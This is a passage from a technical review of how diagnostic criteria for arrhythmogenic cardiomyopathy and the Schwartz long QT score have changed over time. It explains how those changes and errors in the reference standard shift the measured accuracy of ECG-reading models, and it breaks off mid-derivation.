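In 2019 an international group of experts reviewed how the 2010 criteria had performed. *New Diagnostic Approach to Arrhythmogenic Cardiomyopathy* lists their main objections. Besides lacking left-sided rules, the criteria used MRI to measure the ventricle but not to detect scar. They also counted a gene variant as a major finding in probands, so a variant could help diagnose someone whose heart looked normal. In other heart diseases, doctors test a proband's genes after making the diagnosis on clinical grounds.

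Physicians at the University of Padua and colleagues abroad responded in 2020 with the "Padua criteria", based on the routine the Padua team had developed over 30 years. A larger European panel met in Florence in 2022 to revise them. *Proposed diagnostic criteria for arrhythmogenic cardiomyopathy* (Corrado, Anastasakis and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Panel members reviewed the medical literature through PubMed and presented their findings. The panel then voted on each criterion, which needed 80% approval with at least two-thirds of the members taking part. If a criterion failed, the panel discussed it, revised it where necessary and voted again.

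If the 80% is the share of the panel that voted, a criterion could have passed with the support of 53% of the whole panel (two-thirds of 80%). Eight of the document's 27 authors work in Padua, so the revision was not an independent check on the Padua criteria.

A vote measures agreement among experts, not how well a finding separates patients from other people. The 2010 task force at least based its cut-offs on measurements, whereas the 2023 document mostly describes accuracy in words such as "highly specific". Corrado and colleagues themselves ask for further validation before doctors use the criteria routinely.

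The 2023 European criteria are easy to confuse with the European Society of Cardiology's guideline on all cardiomyopathies, published the same year. As Graziano and colleagues explain, the guideline keeps the 2010 criteria for ARVC and has no category for left-sided ACM. Under this guideline, a patient with a scarred left ventricle has "dilated cardiomyopathy" if the ventricle is enlarged and "non-dilated left ventricular cardiomyopathy" if it is not. The non-dilated group also includes patients whose left ventricle is weak but not scarred.

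Most official guidance still follows the 2010 criteria. *Arrhythmogenic cardiomyopathy diagnosis and management*, a systematic review of guidelines, reports that the European guideline and two American documents recommend them, and Kreimer and colleagues called them the standard in 2025. *Non-Dilated Left Ventricular Cardiomyopathy*, a 2026 review, argues that the classifications serve different purposes and do not contradict each other. That may be true in a clinic, but a researcher building a dataset has to choose one.

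### What counts now

The 2023 criteria keep the six categories and the counting rule from 2010, but each ventricle now has its own list of criteria. The table simplifies their wording.

| Category | Right ventricle | Left ventricle |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and function | Major: part of the wall fails to move, moves the wrong way or bulges, and the ventricle is enlarged or weak. Minor: the abnormal movement alone | Minor: a weak ventricle, enlarged or not |
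| Tissue | Major: fibrous replacement in a biopsy. Minor: scar on MRI | Major: scar in three or more segments, typically forming a ring. Minor: scar in one or two segments |
| Recovery (T waves) | Major: inverted in V1 to V3 or beyond, from age 14. Minor: inverted in V1 and V2 only, in males from age 14 | Minor: inverted in V4 to V6 |
| Spread of the impulse | Minor: epsilon wave, or a QRS ending that lasts 55 milliseconds or more | Major: very small QRS complexes in all the limb leads |
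| Arrhythmias | Major: ventricular tachycardia, or more than 500 extrasystoles a day, from the right ventricle and not travelling downwards. Minor: the same, travelling downwards | Minor: ventricular tachycardia from the left ventricle, or extrasystoles from there that are frequent or appear on exercise |
| Family and genes (shared) | Major: a pathogenic variant, or an affected first-degree relative. Minor: a likely pathogenic variant, or weaker family evidence | The same |

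The main addition is scar on MRI. Gadolinium, an injected contrast agent, lingers in scar and makes it look bright on images taken some minutes later. In left-sided ACM the scar usually lies in the outer or middle layer of the wall, whereas the scar of a heart attack starts in the inner layer. Corrado and colleagues note that this ACM scar appears before the wall moves abnormally, so a scan that shows only movement can miss it.

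The right ventricle's wall is thin, and MRI often fails to show scar there. In a Dutch study of 122 variant carriers by Hoogendoorn and colleagues, 41 had a contrast scan, and right ventricular scar was visible in 23 of them (56%).

The 2023 European criteria are stricter than the 2020 Padua criteria, which counted both left ventricular scar in a single segment and a likely pathogenic variant as major findings. The European criteria count both as minor, so a patient with only these two findings has definite disease under the Padua criteria but only possible disease under the European criteria.

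The panel reduced the epsilon wave to a minor finding because it is hard to identify reliably. Graziano, Zorzi and colleagues (2024), in *Contemporary diagnostic approach to arrhythmogenic cardiomyopathy*, add that the wave seldom occurs without other signs of disease, so the change should affect few diagnoses. The panel also dropped the signal-averaged ECG, which it considered inaccurate and which most centres do not routinely use. Bosman and colleagues had already found that the criteria worked better without it.

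The panel also now requires at least one finding, major or minor, from the first two rows of the table for a diagnosis of overt disease. Corrado and colleagues reason that ACM is a disease of the heart's structure, not its ion channels. They describe people with only a variant, an abnormal ECG or an arrhythmia as having "preclinical" or "concealed" disease, which doctors should follow up.

### New limits for the size of the ventricle

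The 2010 criteria had separate major and minor MRI thresholds for right ventricular enlargement and weakness. The 2023 criteria use a single threshold for each.

| Right ventricle on MRI | 2010 major | 2010 minor | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, women (ml/m²) | 100 or more | 90 or more | above 112 |
| Volume, men (ml/m²) | 110 or more | 100 or more | above 121 |
| Share of blood ejected, women | 40% or less | 45% or less | below 51% |
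| Share of blood ejected, men | 40% or less | 45% or less | below 52% |

Athletes have separate limits (above 130 ml/m² and below 52%) because training enlarges the heart. For everyone else, the new limits lie two standard deviations from the average in published studies of normal hearts, so about 2.5% of healthy people fall beyond each one. The limits were not chosen by measuring how many patients they detect.

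The 2023 criteria made the limit for right ventricular volume stricter and the limit for ejection fraction looser. A man with an immobile segment of the right ventricular wall, a volume of 115 ml/m² and an ejection fraction of 55% had a major imaging finding under the 2010 criteria and has a minor one now. A man with the same wall abnormality, a volume of 95 ml/m² and an ejection fraction of 48% had no imaging finding under the 2010 criteria and has a major one now.

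Whether a ventricle counts as enlarged also depends on which normal values a hospital uses. Corrado and colleagues recommend a reference range made with the same type of scan and the same method of tracing the ventricle's outline. The American College of Cardiology's *Cardiac MRI in the Diagnosis of Arrhythmogenic Cardiomyopathy* (2026) describes a woman whose normal range is 44 to 99 ml/m² by 2025 values. Her volume of 156 ml/m² exceeds every limit, but a woman with a volume of 105 ml/m² would have an enlarged ventricle by the 2025 values and a normal one by the limits printed in the 2023 criteria.

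### Two patients under both sets of rules

The first patient is a man with an epsilon wave and an episode of ventricular tachycardia. During the episode his ECG shows left bundle branch block and a superior axis, the pattern of a rhythm that starts in the right ventricle and travels upwards. His echocardiogram and MRI are normal.

The second patient is a woman with a pathogenic variant in the gene for desmoplakin, a desmosomal protein. Her MRI shows a ring of scar in the left ventricle and a normal right ventricle. She has no other findings.

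| | 2010 criteria | 2023 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Man with epsilon wave and tachycardia | Epsilon wave major, tachycardia major: definite ARVC | Epsilon wave minor, tachycardia major, no structural or functional finding: no diagnosis of overt ACM |
| Woman with variant and ring-like scar | Variant major, scar not counted: possible ARVC | Variant major, scar major: definite left-sided ACM |

The man's findings would add up to a borderline diagnosis in 2023, but the structural requirement rules it out. A pathogenic variant would give him two major findings and one minor, and he would still have no diagnosis. Yet he may well have ARVC with a scar too thin for MRI to show. A biopsy showing fibrous replacement would restore his definite diagnosis. Doctors can also look for scar with a catheter that measures voltage inside the heart. The panel accepts this as supporting evidence in some patients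 with sustained ventricular tachycardia, but not as a criterion.

Patients like him may not be rare. Among the Dutch carriers with sustained ventricular tachycardia, 109 had usable data on right ventricular wall motion. In 49 of them (45%), no part of the wall failed to move, moved the wrong way or bulged. Under the 2023 rules, those 49 would need scar, a positive biopsy or a left-sided finding to keep their diagnosis. Some certainly had one of these. The others would lose the diagnosis, even though a patient with a causal variant and a dangerous arrhythmia is unlikely to be a false positive.

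Real patients are less clear-cut than the woman in the example. *The 2020 "Padua Criteria" for Diagnosis and Phenotype Characterization of Arrhythmogenic Cardiomyopathy* (Graziano, Zorzi and colleagues, 2022) describes a 23-year-old woman with fainting spells who had inherited a desmoplakin variant from her father, who had ACM. She had a ring of scar around a left ventricle of normal size and function, and her diagnosis was left-sided ACM. But she also had inverted T waves in V1 and V2 and a prolonged final part of the QRS complex. Both are minor criteria under the 2010 rules, and with the variant they add up to definite ARVC, although her right ventricle was normal. She would be graded "definite" under either set of rules, but for disease in different ventricles.

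### A wider disease

The Padua criteria allowed a diagnosis of purely left-sided ACM in a proband only if a gene test was positive, because doctors cannot reliably tell the scar of inherited ACM from the scar left by myocarditis. The 2023 panel dropped this requirement. ACM now means scarring of either ventricle, from a cause other than blocked coronary arteries, that makes dangerous rhythms likely. Corrado and colleagues list viral myocarditis, cardiac sarcoidosis, lupus, Chagas disease (a parasitic infection) and muscular dystrophy among the causes, and they accept cases of unknown cause. They propose the name "scarring/arrhythmogenic cardiomyopathy". Doctors are supposed to establish the cause after making the diagnosis.

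The target condition has therefore changed. If the target is an inherited disease, a patient with sarcoidosis who meets the 2010 criteria is a false positive, as the Dutch panel judged when it reviewed patients without a variant. Under the 2023 definition, a patient with sarcoidosis and qualifying scars has ACM caused by sarcoidosis. This removes part of the old specificity problem by definition, without making doctors any better at recognising the inherited disease.

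In their review of the new criteria, Graziano and colleagues defend the change on practical grounds. Someone with extensive left ventricular scar, arrhythmias and a negative gene test had no diagnosis under the Padua rules, even with affected relatives. Scar can cause sudden death whatever its origin, and Corrado and colleagues want doctors to consider a defibrillator earlier in scarring disease than in dilated cardiomyopathy, before the heart becomes very weak. Cardiologists already use the names "dilated" and "hypertrophic" cardiomyopathy for both inherited and acquired disease.

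Inherited disease and myocarditis also overlap biologically. In *Imaging features of desmoplakin arrhythmogenic cardiomyopathy*, 11 of 37 patients with a desmoplakin variant (30%) had a history of myocarditis, compared with 3 of 33 patients (9%) who had variants in other desmosome genes and mainly right-sided disease. One of the Padua group's own patients, a 39-year-old man, had chest pain that resembled a heart attack, but his coronary arteries were normal and MRI suggested acute myocarditis. A biopsy then showed fat and scar as well as inflammation. Genetic testing found a damaging variant in both copies of a desmosome gene, so excluding everyone with myocarditis would have excluded a patient with inherited disease.

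However, the cause matters for treatment and for relatives, so a label that leaves it out is less informative. The family criterion makes this worse. It counts an affected first-degree relative "who meets diagnostic criteria" as a major finding, without requiring that relative's disease to be inherited. Read literally, this gives a woman a major finding if her brother meets the criteria because of a scar from a viral infection. A careful clinician would not count it, but software that applies the table to hospital records might.

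The new rules also depend more on MRI, which was the most common source of mistaken diagnoses in the Johns Hopkins series that Sampognaro and colleagues reviewed. Abnormal movement in a right ventricle of normal size and function again counts as a minor finding. Scan readers often misjudge this movement, and Corrado and colleagues give that as a reason for keeping the finding minor.

### The same patients under old and new rules

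In the earliest comparison, *Evolving Diagnostic Criteria for Arrhythmogenic Cardiomyopathy* (2021), Corrado, Zorzi and colleagues in Padua applied the 2020 criteria to 112 patients they had diagnosed under the 2010 criteria between 2015 and 2019 (the published grades add up to 111).

| 2010 grade | Patients | Result under the Padua criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Definite | 87 | 51 now have disease in both ventricles |
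| Borderline | 15 | 5 have definite ARVC, 6 have disease in both ventricles |
| Possible | 9 | 7 have left-sided disease |

Every patient in this study already had at least a possible diagnosis under the 2010 criteria, so the figures exclude anyone those criteria missed entirely. No independent evidence showed that the new classifications were correct.

Evidence on the missed cases comes from studies of people with variants in genes for left-sided disease. Corrado and colleagues cite a US series of 91 patients with desmoplakin disease, in which 49% of those with mainly left-sided disease did not meet the 2010 criteria. In another group of 72 probands with desmoplakin variants, the Padua criteria raised the number of definite diagnoses by 35%. Among 679 carriers of one phospholamban variant, 96% did not meet the 2010 criteria when first examined. Many of those carriers probably had no visible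 disease yet, so 96% is not the share of cases missed.

The design of these comparisons favours the newer rules, because every participant has a causal variant and therefore one major finding before the scan. Under the Padua criteria, a single segment of scar was then enough to make the diagnosis definite. The 2023 criteria require three segments for a major finding, so their gain over the older rules is likely to be smaller, although Corrado and colleagues expect a similar one.

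*The phenotypic and genetic features of arrhythmogenic cardiomyopathy in the pediatric population* reports near-perfect agreement between the 2010 and the Padua criteria, with 12 of 13 children having definite disease under both. However, the study included only children whose ACM both sets of criteria had confirmed, so serious disagreement was impossible.

The largest recent study tested only the imaging limits. Carrick, Muller and colleagues, in *Updated quantitative thresholds for cardiac magnetic resonance imaging-based diagnosis*, published online in November 2025, re-scored 430 patients with ARVC at Johns Hopkins using modern normal values and otherwise kept the 2010 rules. Of the patients with a major imaging finding, 18.3% dropped to a minor one and 10.5% lost it altogether. Of those with a minor finding, 35.0% lost it. But the diagnosis changed for only four of the 430 patients.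 One patient's diagnosis became borderline, and three patients lost theirs. One of these three later had a ventricular arrhythmia, which the researchers attribute to a different inherited cardiomyopathy.

Most patients kept their diagnosis because they had more findings than it required. Carrick and colleagues conclude that the new limits improve specificity without reducing sensitivity, but their study enrolled only patients with ARVC, so it could not measure specificity in the usual sense. Diagnoses would probably change more often among newly referred patients, many of whom have just enough findings for a diagnosis or are one short. The study also shows that the new limits would change more than a quarter of the positive labels for a model trained to predict "major finding on MRI", but fewer than 1% for a model trained to predict "definite ARVC".

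### Scoring an old model on new labels

Suppose researchers train a model on 2010 labels and, measured against those labels, it has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, like the model in the earlier example of 1,000 patients.

A panel then relabels the same patients using the 2023 criteria. Ten lose the diagnosis because their hearts look normal on scans, and 40 with left-sided scar gain it. These numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from the criteria.

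| Definite disease | Patients | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Under both sets of criteria | 90 | 71 |
| Under the 2010 criteria only | 10 | 9 |
| Under the 2023 criteria only | 40 | 8 |
| Under neither | 860 | 82 |
| Total | 1,000 | 170 |

The same model, on the same ECGs, now detects 79 of 130 cases, so its sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 61%. Its specificity is still about 90% (779 of 870).

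The largest loss comes from the 40 patients with left-sided disease. In the training data, people like them were labeled "no disease" unless they had enough right-sided findings, so the model learned to give their ECGs low scores. The ten patients who lost the diagnosis have strikingly abnormal ECGs, so the model flags nearly all of them, and each flag now counts as a false positive.

Retraining on 2023 labels would help with left-sided disease, but the available examples cover only part of it. *The Diagnostic and Prognostic Value of the 12-Lead ECG* describes 125 patients with left-sided ACM, of whom 119 had a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant, most often in desmoplakin. A model trained on such patients would learn the ECG of inherited disease, and its accuracy would remain unknown in people whose scar came from sarcoidosis or a virus, who now also count as cases.

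Old datasets are also hard to relabel. A researcher can apply the new rules to a file that records each finding separately, but not to one that records only "definite ARVC". Even detailed files may lack the decisive scan. Of the 86 Dutch carriers who had an MRI, only 41 received the contrast agent that shows scar. If a researcher treats the missing scans as normal, people with left-sided disease end up back in the control group.

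## The long QT score and its test against genetic results

The criteria for long QT syndrome (LQTS) have also changed several times, but they are easier to check than those for arrhythmogenic cardiomyopathy. Laboratories find a causal variant in most patients with LQTS, so researchers can score a group of people, test their genes and count how often the two results agree. One team found that the score had a sensitivity of 19%, and another found 89%. The gap is partly due to differences in the version of the score and partly to differences in the people tested.

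### From a list to a points system

Schwartz proposed the first formal criteria for long QT syndrome (LQTS) in *Idiopathic long QT syndrome* (1985). Medical Algorithms' *The 1985 diagnostic criteria of Schwartz for the long QT syndrome* reproduces them. The major findings were a QTc above 440 milliseconds, fainting under stress, and a relative with LQTS. The minor findings were deafness from birth (which accompanies a rare, severe form of the syndrome), T waves that alternate in shape from beat to beat, a slow heart rate in a child, and an abnormal recovery phase on the ECG. Diagnosis required two major findings, or one major and two minor.

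In *Diagnostic criteria for the long QT syndrome*, Schwartz, Moss and colleagues (1993) explained why correct diagnosis mattered. Among untreated patients with symptoms, 20% died within a year of their first faint and about half within ten years, while treatment cut long-term mortality to below 5%. Doctors often mistook the fainting for epilepsy. They also criticised the 1985 list because nobody had tested its 440 ms cut-off as a diagnostic limit. A difference of a few milliseconds decided whether a patient counted as normal or abnormal, and two people measuring the same ECG can easily differ by that much.

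Their solution was to assign points, with more for a longer QTc. The table shows the current version, from a review by Schwartz and Lia Crotti (2025).

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| QTc of 480 ms or more | 3 |
| QTc of 460–479 ms | 2 |
| QTc of 450–459 ms, males only | 1 |
| QTc of 480 ms or more, four minutes after an exercise test | 1 |
| Torsades de pointes | 2 |
| T waves that alternate from beat to beat | 1 |
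| Notched T waves in three leads | 1 |
| Heart rate below the 2nd percentile for age | 0.5 |
| Fainting with stress | 2 |
| Fainting without stress | 1 |
| Deafness from birth | 0.5 |
| Family member with confirmed LQTS | 1 |
| Unexplained sudden cardiac death of an immediate relative under 30 | 0.5 |

A total of 3.5 or more means a high probability of LQTS, 1.5 to 3 an intermediate one, and 1 or less a low one. A patient cannot get points for both fainting and torsades de pointes, and the same relative cannot count twice. The ECG findings count only if the patient takes no drug that lengthens the QT interval and has no other condition that does.

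In the 1993 score, a high probability of LQTS started at 4 points. Schwartz lowered the threshold to 3.5 in 2006. He and Crotti added the exercise item in a 2011 editorial, *QTc behavior during exercise and genetic testing for the long-QT syndrome*, which accompanied *Derivation and validation of a simple exercise-based algorithm* (2011), a study of asymptomatic first-degree relatives of patients with known variants. Exercise helps because the potassium current that is weak in the most common type of LQTS matters most during exertion, when the QT interval has to shorten to fit a faster heartbeat. *Genetic and Clinical Advances in Congenital Long QT Syndrome* (Mizusawa, Horie and Wilde, 2014) summarises the result for 69 relatives whose resting QTc was normal or borderline. A QTc of at least 445 ms four minutes into recovery separated carriers from non-carriers, and no non-carrier reached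 480 ms. The 2011 item's cut-off of 480 ms therefore produced no false positives in that small group, but it missed some carriers whom a lower cut-off would have caught.

Published tables of the score can contain errors, so anyone who programs it from one should check it against another. The text of *Genetic testing for the long QT syndrome* (Schwartz, 2012) correctly sets the threshold for high probability at 3.5 points, but its table sets it at 5. The table in Mizusawa and colleagues gives 2 points for a QTc of 460–470 ms and 3 for one above 480 ms, so a QTc of 475 ms scores no points.

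### One patient under each version

Consider a 16-year-old girl who fainted while sitting in class. Her QTc is 465 milliseconds, and four minutes after an exercise test it is 490. Her brother died suddenly at 19 without explanation. She has no other findings.

| Version | Her findings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | QTc above 440: one major | No diagnosis |
| 1993 | 2 (QTc) + 1 (faint) + 0.5 (brother) = 3.5 | Intermediate, since 4 was the threshold |
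| 2006 | 3.5 | High probability |
| 2011 | 3.5 + 1 (exercise) = 4.5 | High probability |

If a second cardiologist reads her resting QTc as 455 milliseconds, she loses two points, because a girl gets none for that value. Her score falls to 2.5, which is intermediate even with the exercise test included. A boy would lose only one point from the same rereading. Schwartz and Crotti advise allowing for a measurement error of about 10 milliseconds, which is the difference between the two readings. The 1993 team wanted to get away from a single cut-off that sorted patients into normal and abnormal, but a woman's score still changes by two points at 460 milliseconds.

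The score also depends on how a laboratory measures the QT interval. One common method ends the interval where a tangent to the falling slope of the T wave meets the baseline. Schwartz and Crotti prefer to follow the T wave back to the baseline and warn that the tangent often gives too short an interval. Two hospitals can therefore apply the criteria correctly to the same patients and produce different labels.

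### The 2007 test in relatives

Hofman, Wilde and colleagues (2007) tested the existing criteria but did not revise the Schwartz score in *Diagnostic criteria for congenital long QT syndrome in the era of molecular genetics*. They studied 513 relatives, all over the age of ten, of 77 consecutive probands with a known disease-causing variant. Of these relatives, 208 carried a disease-causing variant and 305 did not.

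Hofman and colleagues used the DNA result as the reference standard and tested three ways of predicting it. These were the Schwartz score with the 1993 threshold of 4, the Keating criteria, which also combine the ECG with clinical findings, and QTc alone. For QTc, they chose the cut-off that best separated carriers from non-carriers, which was 430 milliseconds. Counts marked "about" are calculated from the published percentages.

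| Method | Carriers flagged (of 208) | Non-carriers flagged (of 305) | Sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz score, 4 or more | 41 | about 3 | 19% / 99% |
| Keating criteria | about 75 | about 3 | 36% / 99% |
| QTc alone, 430 ms or more | about 150 | about 43 | 72% / 86% |

(41 of 208 is 19.7%, so 20% would be the better rounding.)

Hofman and colleagues concluded that both sets of criteria were specific but far too insensitive for clinical use. They recommended a DNA test when the family's variant is known and, for ECG screening, preferred the simple QTc cut-off to either set of criteria. The cut-off's figures of 72% and 86% are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same relatives they tested it on.

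A high Schwartz score is informative in such a family, since roughly 93% of the relatives who reached 4 points were carriers. A low score is almost useless for ruling out carrier status, because about 36% of the relatives who scored below 4 were carriers, compared with 41% of all relatives. A QTc below 430 ms is more useful, but a relative with that result still has about an 18% chance of being a carrier.

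### The 2016 test in patients

*Impact of Updated Diagnostic Criteria for Long QT Syndrome on Clinical Detection* (Hayashi, Konno and colleagues, 2016) compared the 1993, 2006 and 2011 versions of the score in the same 132 patients. Cardiac screening had identified them by a long QTc, a suspicious history or both, and all had taken an exercise test. Gene tests found a variant in 54 of them.

| Version | High probability | Of whom carriers | Of whom non-carriers | Sensitivity | Specificity |
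|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 (4 or more) | 32 | 25 | 7 | 46% | 91% |
| 2006 (3.5 or more) | 36 | 27 | 9 | 50% | 88% |
| 2011 (3.5 or more, with exercise) | 62 | 48 | 14 | 89% | 82% |

Lowering the threshold in 2006 moved only four patients into the high group, two of them carriers. The exercise item in the 2011 version moved 26, of whom 21 were carriers. The item adds one point, so all 26 must already have scored 2.5 or 3, just below the threshold of 3.5. Among patients with an intermediate score, 53% were carriers under the older versions and 15% under the 2011 version.

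Specificity fell somewhat with this gain, but the patients rated high were about as likely to be carriers as before (78%, 75% and 77% under the three versions). Mizusawa and colleagues cite other research in which laboratories found a causal variant in about 75% of patients with a score of 4 or more.

Some of the 14 non-carriers in the high group may still have LQTS. According to Schwartz and Crotti, 10–15% of LQTS patients have a negative gene test, so the true specificity may be higher than 82%. Other non-carriers may have had a long QT interval for a different reason. Schwartz and Crotti warn that heavy training can prolong the QT interval in teenagers enough to mimic the syndrome. These teenagers typically have no symptoms, no family history and a negative gene test, and their QT interval returns to normal after they train less for three or four months.

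The 89% sensitivity also depends on having an exercise test for every patient. Hospital records often lack one, and a researcher who scores a missing test as zero is in effect using the 2006 version. In these 132 patients, that would have reduced the sensitivity to 50%.

### Why relatives give the lower figure

The revisions explain only part of the difference between 19% and 89%. Hayashi and colleagues also applied the 1993 version, with the same threshold of 4 that Hofman and colleagues used. It detected 46% of the carriers among the patients and 19% of those among the relatives. Because the rules were the same for both groups, this gap must come from differences between the patients and the relatives.

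Schwartz's 2012 article uses an imaginary family as an example. A boy faints at school and has a QTc of 500 ms. His mother has never had symptoms, but her QTc is 470 ms. His father's is 420 ms and his sister's is 430 ms. Schwartz considers it almost certain that the boy inherited long QT syndrome from his mother. His sister may have inherited it too.

The boy has 3 points for his QTc and 1 or 2 for the faint, so every version since 1993 puts him in the high group. His mother has 2 points for her QTc and 1 for her affected son, for a total of 3 and an intermediate probability. His sister has 1 point for her affected brother and a low probability. If all three carry the variant, the score identifies one carrier out of three. But Hofman and colleagues counted only relatives, and the boy is the proband, so a study like theirs would include only his mother and sister, and the score would miss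 both.

People usually become probands because they fainted or had a strikingly abnormal ECG, and the score counts both. Relatives enter a study because someone else in the family is ill. According to Schwartz's 2012 article, the QT interval is normal in 37% of carriers with LQTS type 1, 19% with type 2 and 10% with type 3, the three most common genetic types. A relative with no symptoms or other findings gets one point for family history and needs a QTc of at least 480 ms to reach 4. Every relative of a confirmed case gets the family history point, so it doesn't help distinguish carriers from non-carriers.

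Hayashi and colleagues' patients were closer to probands. They all had a long QTc, a suspicious history or both, and these features account for most of the score's points. Carriers with neither could not enter the study, so it could not count those the score would have missed. The same selection happens in ordinary clinics. Schwartz advises a gene test for everyone with more than 3 points, and a clinic that follows this advice without also testing relatives will find few carriers with low scores, so its records would make the score look far more sensitive than it is.

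Specificity also depends on who is studied. Hofman and colleagues' non-carriers were mostly healthy people tested for a variant already known in the family, so a negative result meant they almost certainly did not have the syndrome. Hayashi and colleagues' non-carriers had a long QTc or a worrying history, and a negative test could not rule out a variant that laboratories do not yet recognise. Unsurprisingly, the 1993 version had a specificity of 99% in the relatives and 91% in the patients.

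Given the 19% figure, a score below 4 cannot rule out that a relative is a carrier. If a researcher used the 1993 score to label these 513 relatives from a family clinic as cases or controls, 167 carriers would be labelled controls and would make up more than a third of that group.

Many of the 167 carriers probably had a normal QT interval and no symptoms, and some will never have symptoms, so the result does not show that the score misses four in five people who are ill. A low score for these carriers is correct if the target condition is visible disease, but wrong if it is the variant. The variant often matters more to a doctor. In Schwartz's story, the sister gets tonsillitis a few months later, her paediatrician prescribes erythromycin (an antibiotic that blocks one of the heart's potassium channels), and she dies of torsades de pointes. Mizusawa and colleagues report that carriers with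 a normal QTc have a lower risk of a fatal arrhythmia than carriers with a long QTc, but more than ten times the risk of relatives with neither the variant nor a long QTc.

The 19% also does not apply to the current version, which has a lower threshold and includes the exercise item. It is unclear how much these changes would help relatives. The American College of Cardiology's *Clinical Detection of LQTS Mutation Carriers* (2016), a commentary on Hayashi and colleagues' results, suggests that exercise testing can move more silent carriers into the high group. The exercise item adds one point, which is enough for people who already have 2.5 or 3 points, such as the mother in Schwartz's family. The sister would only go from 1 point to 2, so the test may well reveal that she is a carrier without giving her a high score. To reach 3.5, she would need something more, such as notched T waves together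 with an unexplained sudden death in the family.

### A score with the gene in it

The versions up to 2011 leave out the gene test. By 2013 experts had accepted that a pathogenic variant was sufficient for the diagnosis whatever the QTc, and a later version of the score turns this into points. The Merck Manual's *Modified Schwartz Score for Long QT Syndrome (LQTS)* compares it with the 2011 version and cites among its sources the European Society of Cardiology's 2022 guideline on ventricular arrhythmias, where the changes come from. There are three:

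- a pathogenic variant earns 3.5 points
- a QTc of 480 or more earns 3.5 points instead of 3
- deafness from birth no longer counts

A patient meets the guideline's criteria for LQTS with a score above 3, which in practice means at least 3.5 because points come in halves. A pathogenic variant is enough by itself, as is a QTc of 480 ms. A man with a QTc of 400 ms, no symptoms and no family history therefore has LQTS under this version if a laboratory finds a pathogenic variant, although he scores 0 under the 2011 version.

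Both versions are in use. Schwartz and Crotti's 2025 review lists the 2011 items, with no points for a variant, while *Congenital Long QT Syndrome*, another recent review, gives the modified score as the basis for diagnosis. A dataset that describes its cases only as "Schwartz score of 3.5 or more" could follow either version. The two versions differ most in how they classify carriers with a normal resting ECG, who are also the hardest cases for a model that reads ECGs. Schwartz and Crotti describe the score as a tool for preliminary assessment by doctors without special experience of the syndrome, so using it as the final answer goes beyond that purpose.

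Genetic results cannot be an independent test of the modified score, because carrying a variant guarantees at least 3.5 points. For the 208 carriers among the relatives studied by Hofman and colleagues, the sensitivity would rise from 19% to 100%. It would also be 100% in Hayashi and colleagues' patients and in any other group, however badly the remaining items worked. This is an extreme case of incorporation bias, the distortion that arises when the same information goes into both the test and the reference standard.

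Specificity against the gene test would still be informative, since a non-carrier can reach 3.5 points through a long QTc or a faint. It would probably be no better than before, because a QTc of 480 ms is now enough on its own. To measure how well the clinical items work, researchers have to remove the gene points and compare the remaining score with the DNA result. Marcus and colleagues did this with the 2010 criteria by rescoring carriers without the genetic criterion.

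The guideline sets the threshold of the modified score at more than 3 points, while the Merck Manual sets it at 3.0 or more. The mother in Schwartz's family has exactly 3 points before genetic testing, so she would be diagnosed with LQTS under the manual but not under the guideline.

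## How errors in the reference standard change measured accuracy

Wrong reference diagnoses can make a model look less or more accurate than it is. The size and direction of the distortion depend on how often the reference diagnoses are wrong and whether the model is wrong about the same patients.

### Two imperfect tests on 1,000 patients

Suppose doctors refer 1,000 patients for suspected ARVC and 400 of them have it. The reference standard, a set of expert criteria, has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, so it diagnoses ARVC in 360 of the 400 patients who have it and 90 of the 600 who do not. A model that reads ECGs has a true sensitivity and specificity of 90%, so it flags 360 of the 400 and 60 of the 600.

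The numbers are invented but lie within the range of the earlier results for the 2010 criteria.

The researcher testing the model does not know who the 400 are and can only compare the model's answers with diagnoses based on the criteria. Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, calls the results "apparent" sensitivity and specificity. Apparent sensitivity is the share of reference-positive patients whom the model flags, and apparent specificity is the share of reference-negative patients whom it does not flag.

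Assume for now that the two err independently, so that the model is no more likely to miss a patient because the criteria missed him. The model then flags 90% of the diseased patients the criteria found and 90% of those they missed, and it wrongly flags 10% of the healthy patients in either column. ("Healthy" here means only that they do not have ARVC.)

| | Reference positive | Reference negative | Total |
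|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, model positive | 324 | 36 | 360 |
| Diseased, model negative | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Healthy, model positive | 9 | 51 | 60 |
| Healthy, model negative | 81 | 459 | 540 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

Apparent sensitivity is (324 + 9) / 450, or 74%, and apparent specificity is (4 + 459) / 550, or 84%, although the true value of each is 90%.

Write *p* for the share of patients with the disease, Se and Sp for the model's true sensitivity and specificity, and Se_R and Sp_R for those of the reference. The general formulas, which Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derive, are:

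apparent sensitivity = [*p* · Se · Se_R + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp)(1 − Sp_R)] / [*p* · Se_R + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp_R)]

apparent specificity = [(1 − *p*) · Sp · Sp_R + *p*(1 − Se)(1 − Se_R)] / [(1 − *p*) · Sp_R + *p*(1 − Se_R)]

Of the 450 patients with a positive reference result, 360 (80%) have the disease and 90 (20%) do not. The model flags 90% of those with the disease and 10% of those without it, so its apparent sensitivity is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74. Subtil and colleagues show that, when the errors of the model and the reference are independent, apparent sensitivity is correct only if the reference has perfect specificity, and apparent specificity only if the reference has perfect sensitivity. For any model that does better than chance, false positives in the reference therefore lower apparent sensitivity, and missed cases lower apparent specificity.

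Errors in the reference standard also lower measured sensitivity and specificity more for better models. They have no effect on a model that flags people at random and the largest effect on a perfect model. A perfect model would flag exactly the 400 diseased patients, so it would agree with the criteria on 360 of the 450 positives and 510 of the 550 negatives, for a measured sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 93%.

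### When the two tests are wrong about the same people

A model's errors are often not independent of errors in the reference standard. Many tests detect severe disease more easily than mild disease, so they tend to miss the same mild cases. An ECG model may also share errors with diagnostic criteria that include ECG findings, because both rely on the ECG.

In the example the model makes 100 errors (40 missed cases and 60 false alarms) and the reference makes 130 (40 and 90). The two tests disagree about a patient when exactly one of them is wrong. When both are wrong they agree, and the study counts that as a correct answer. If *w* is the number of patients whom both misjudge, the calculation reduces to:

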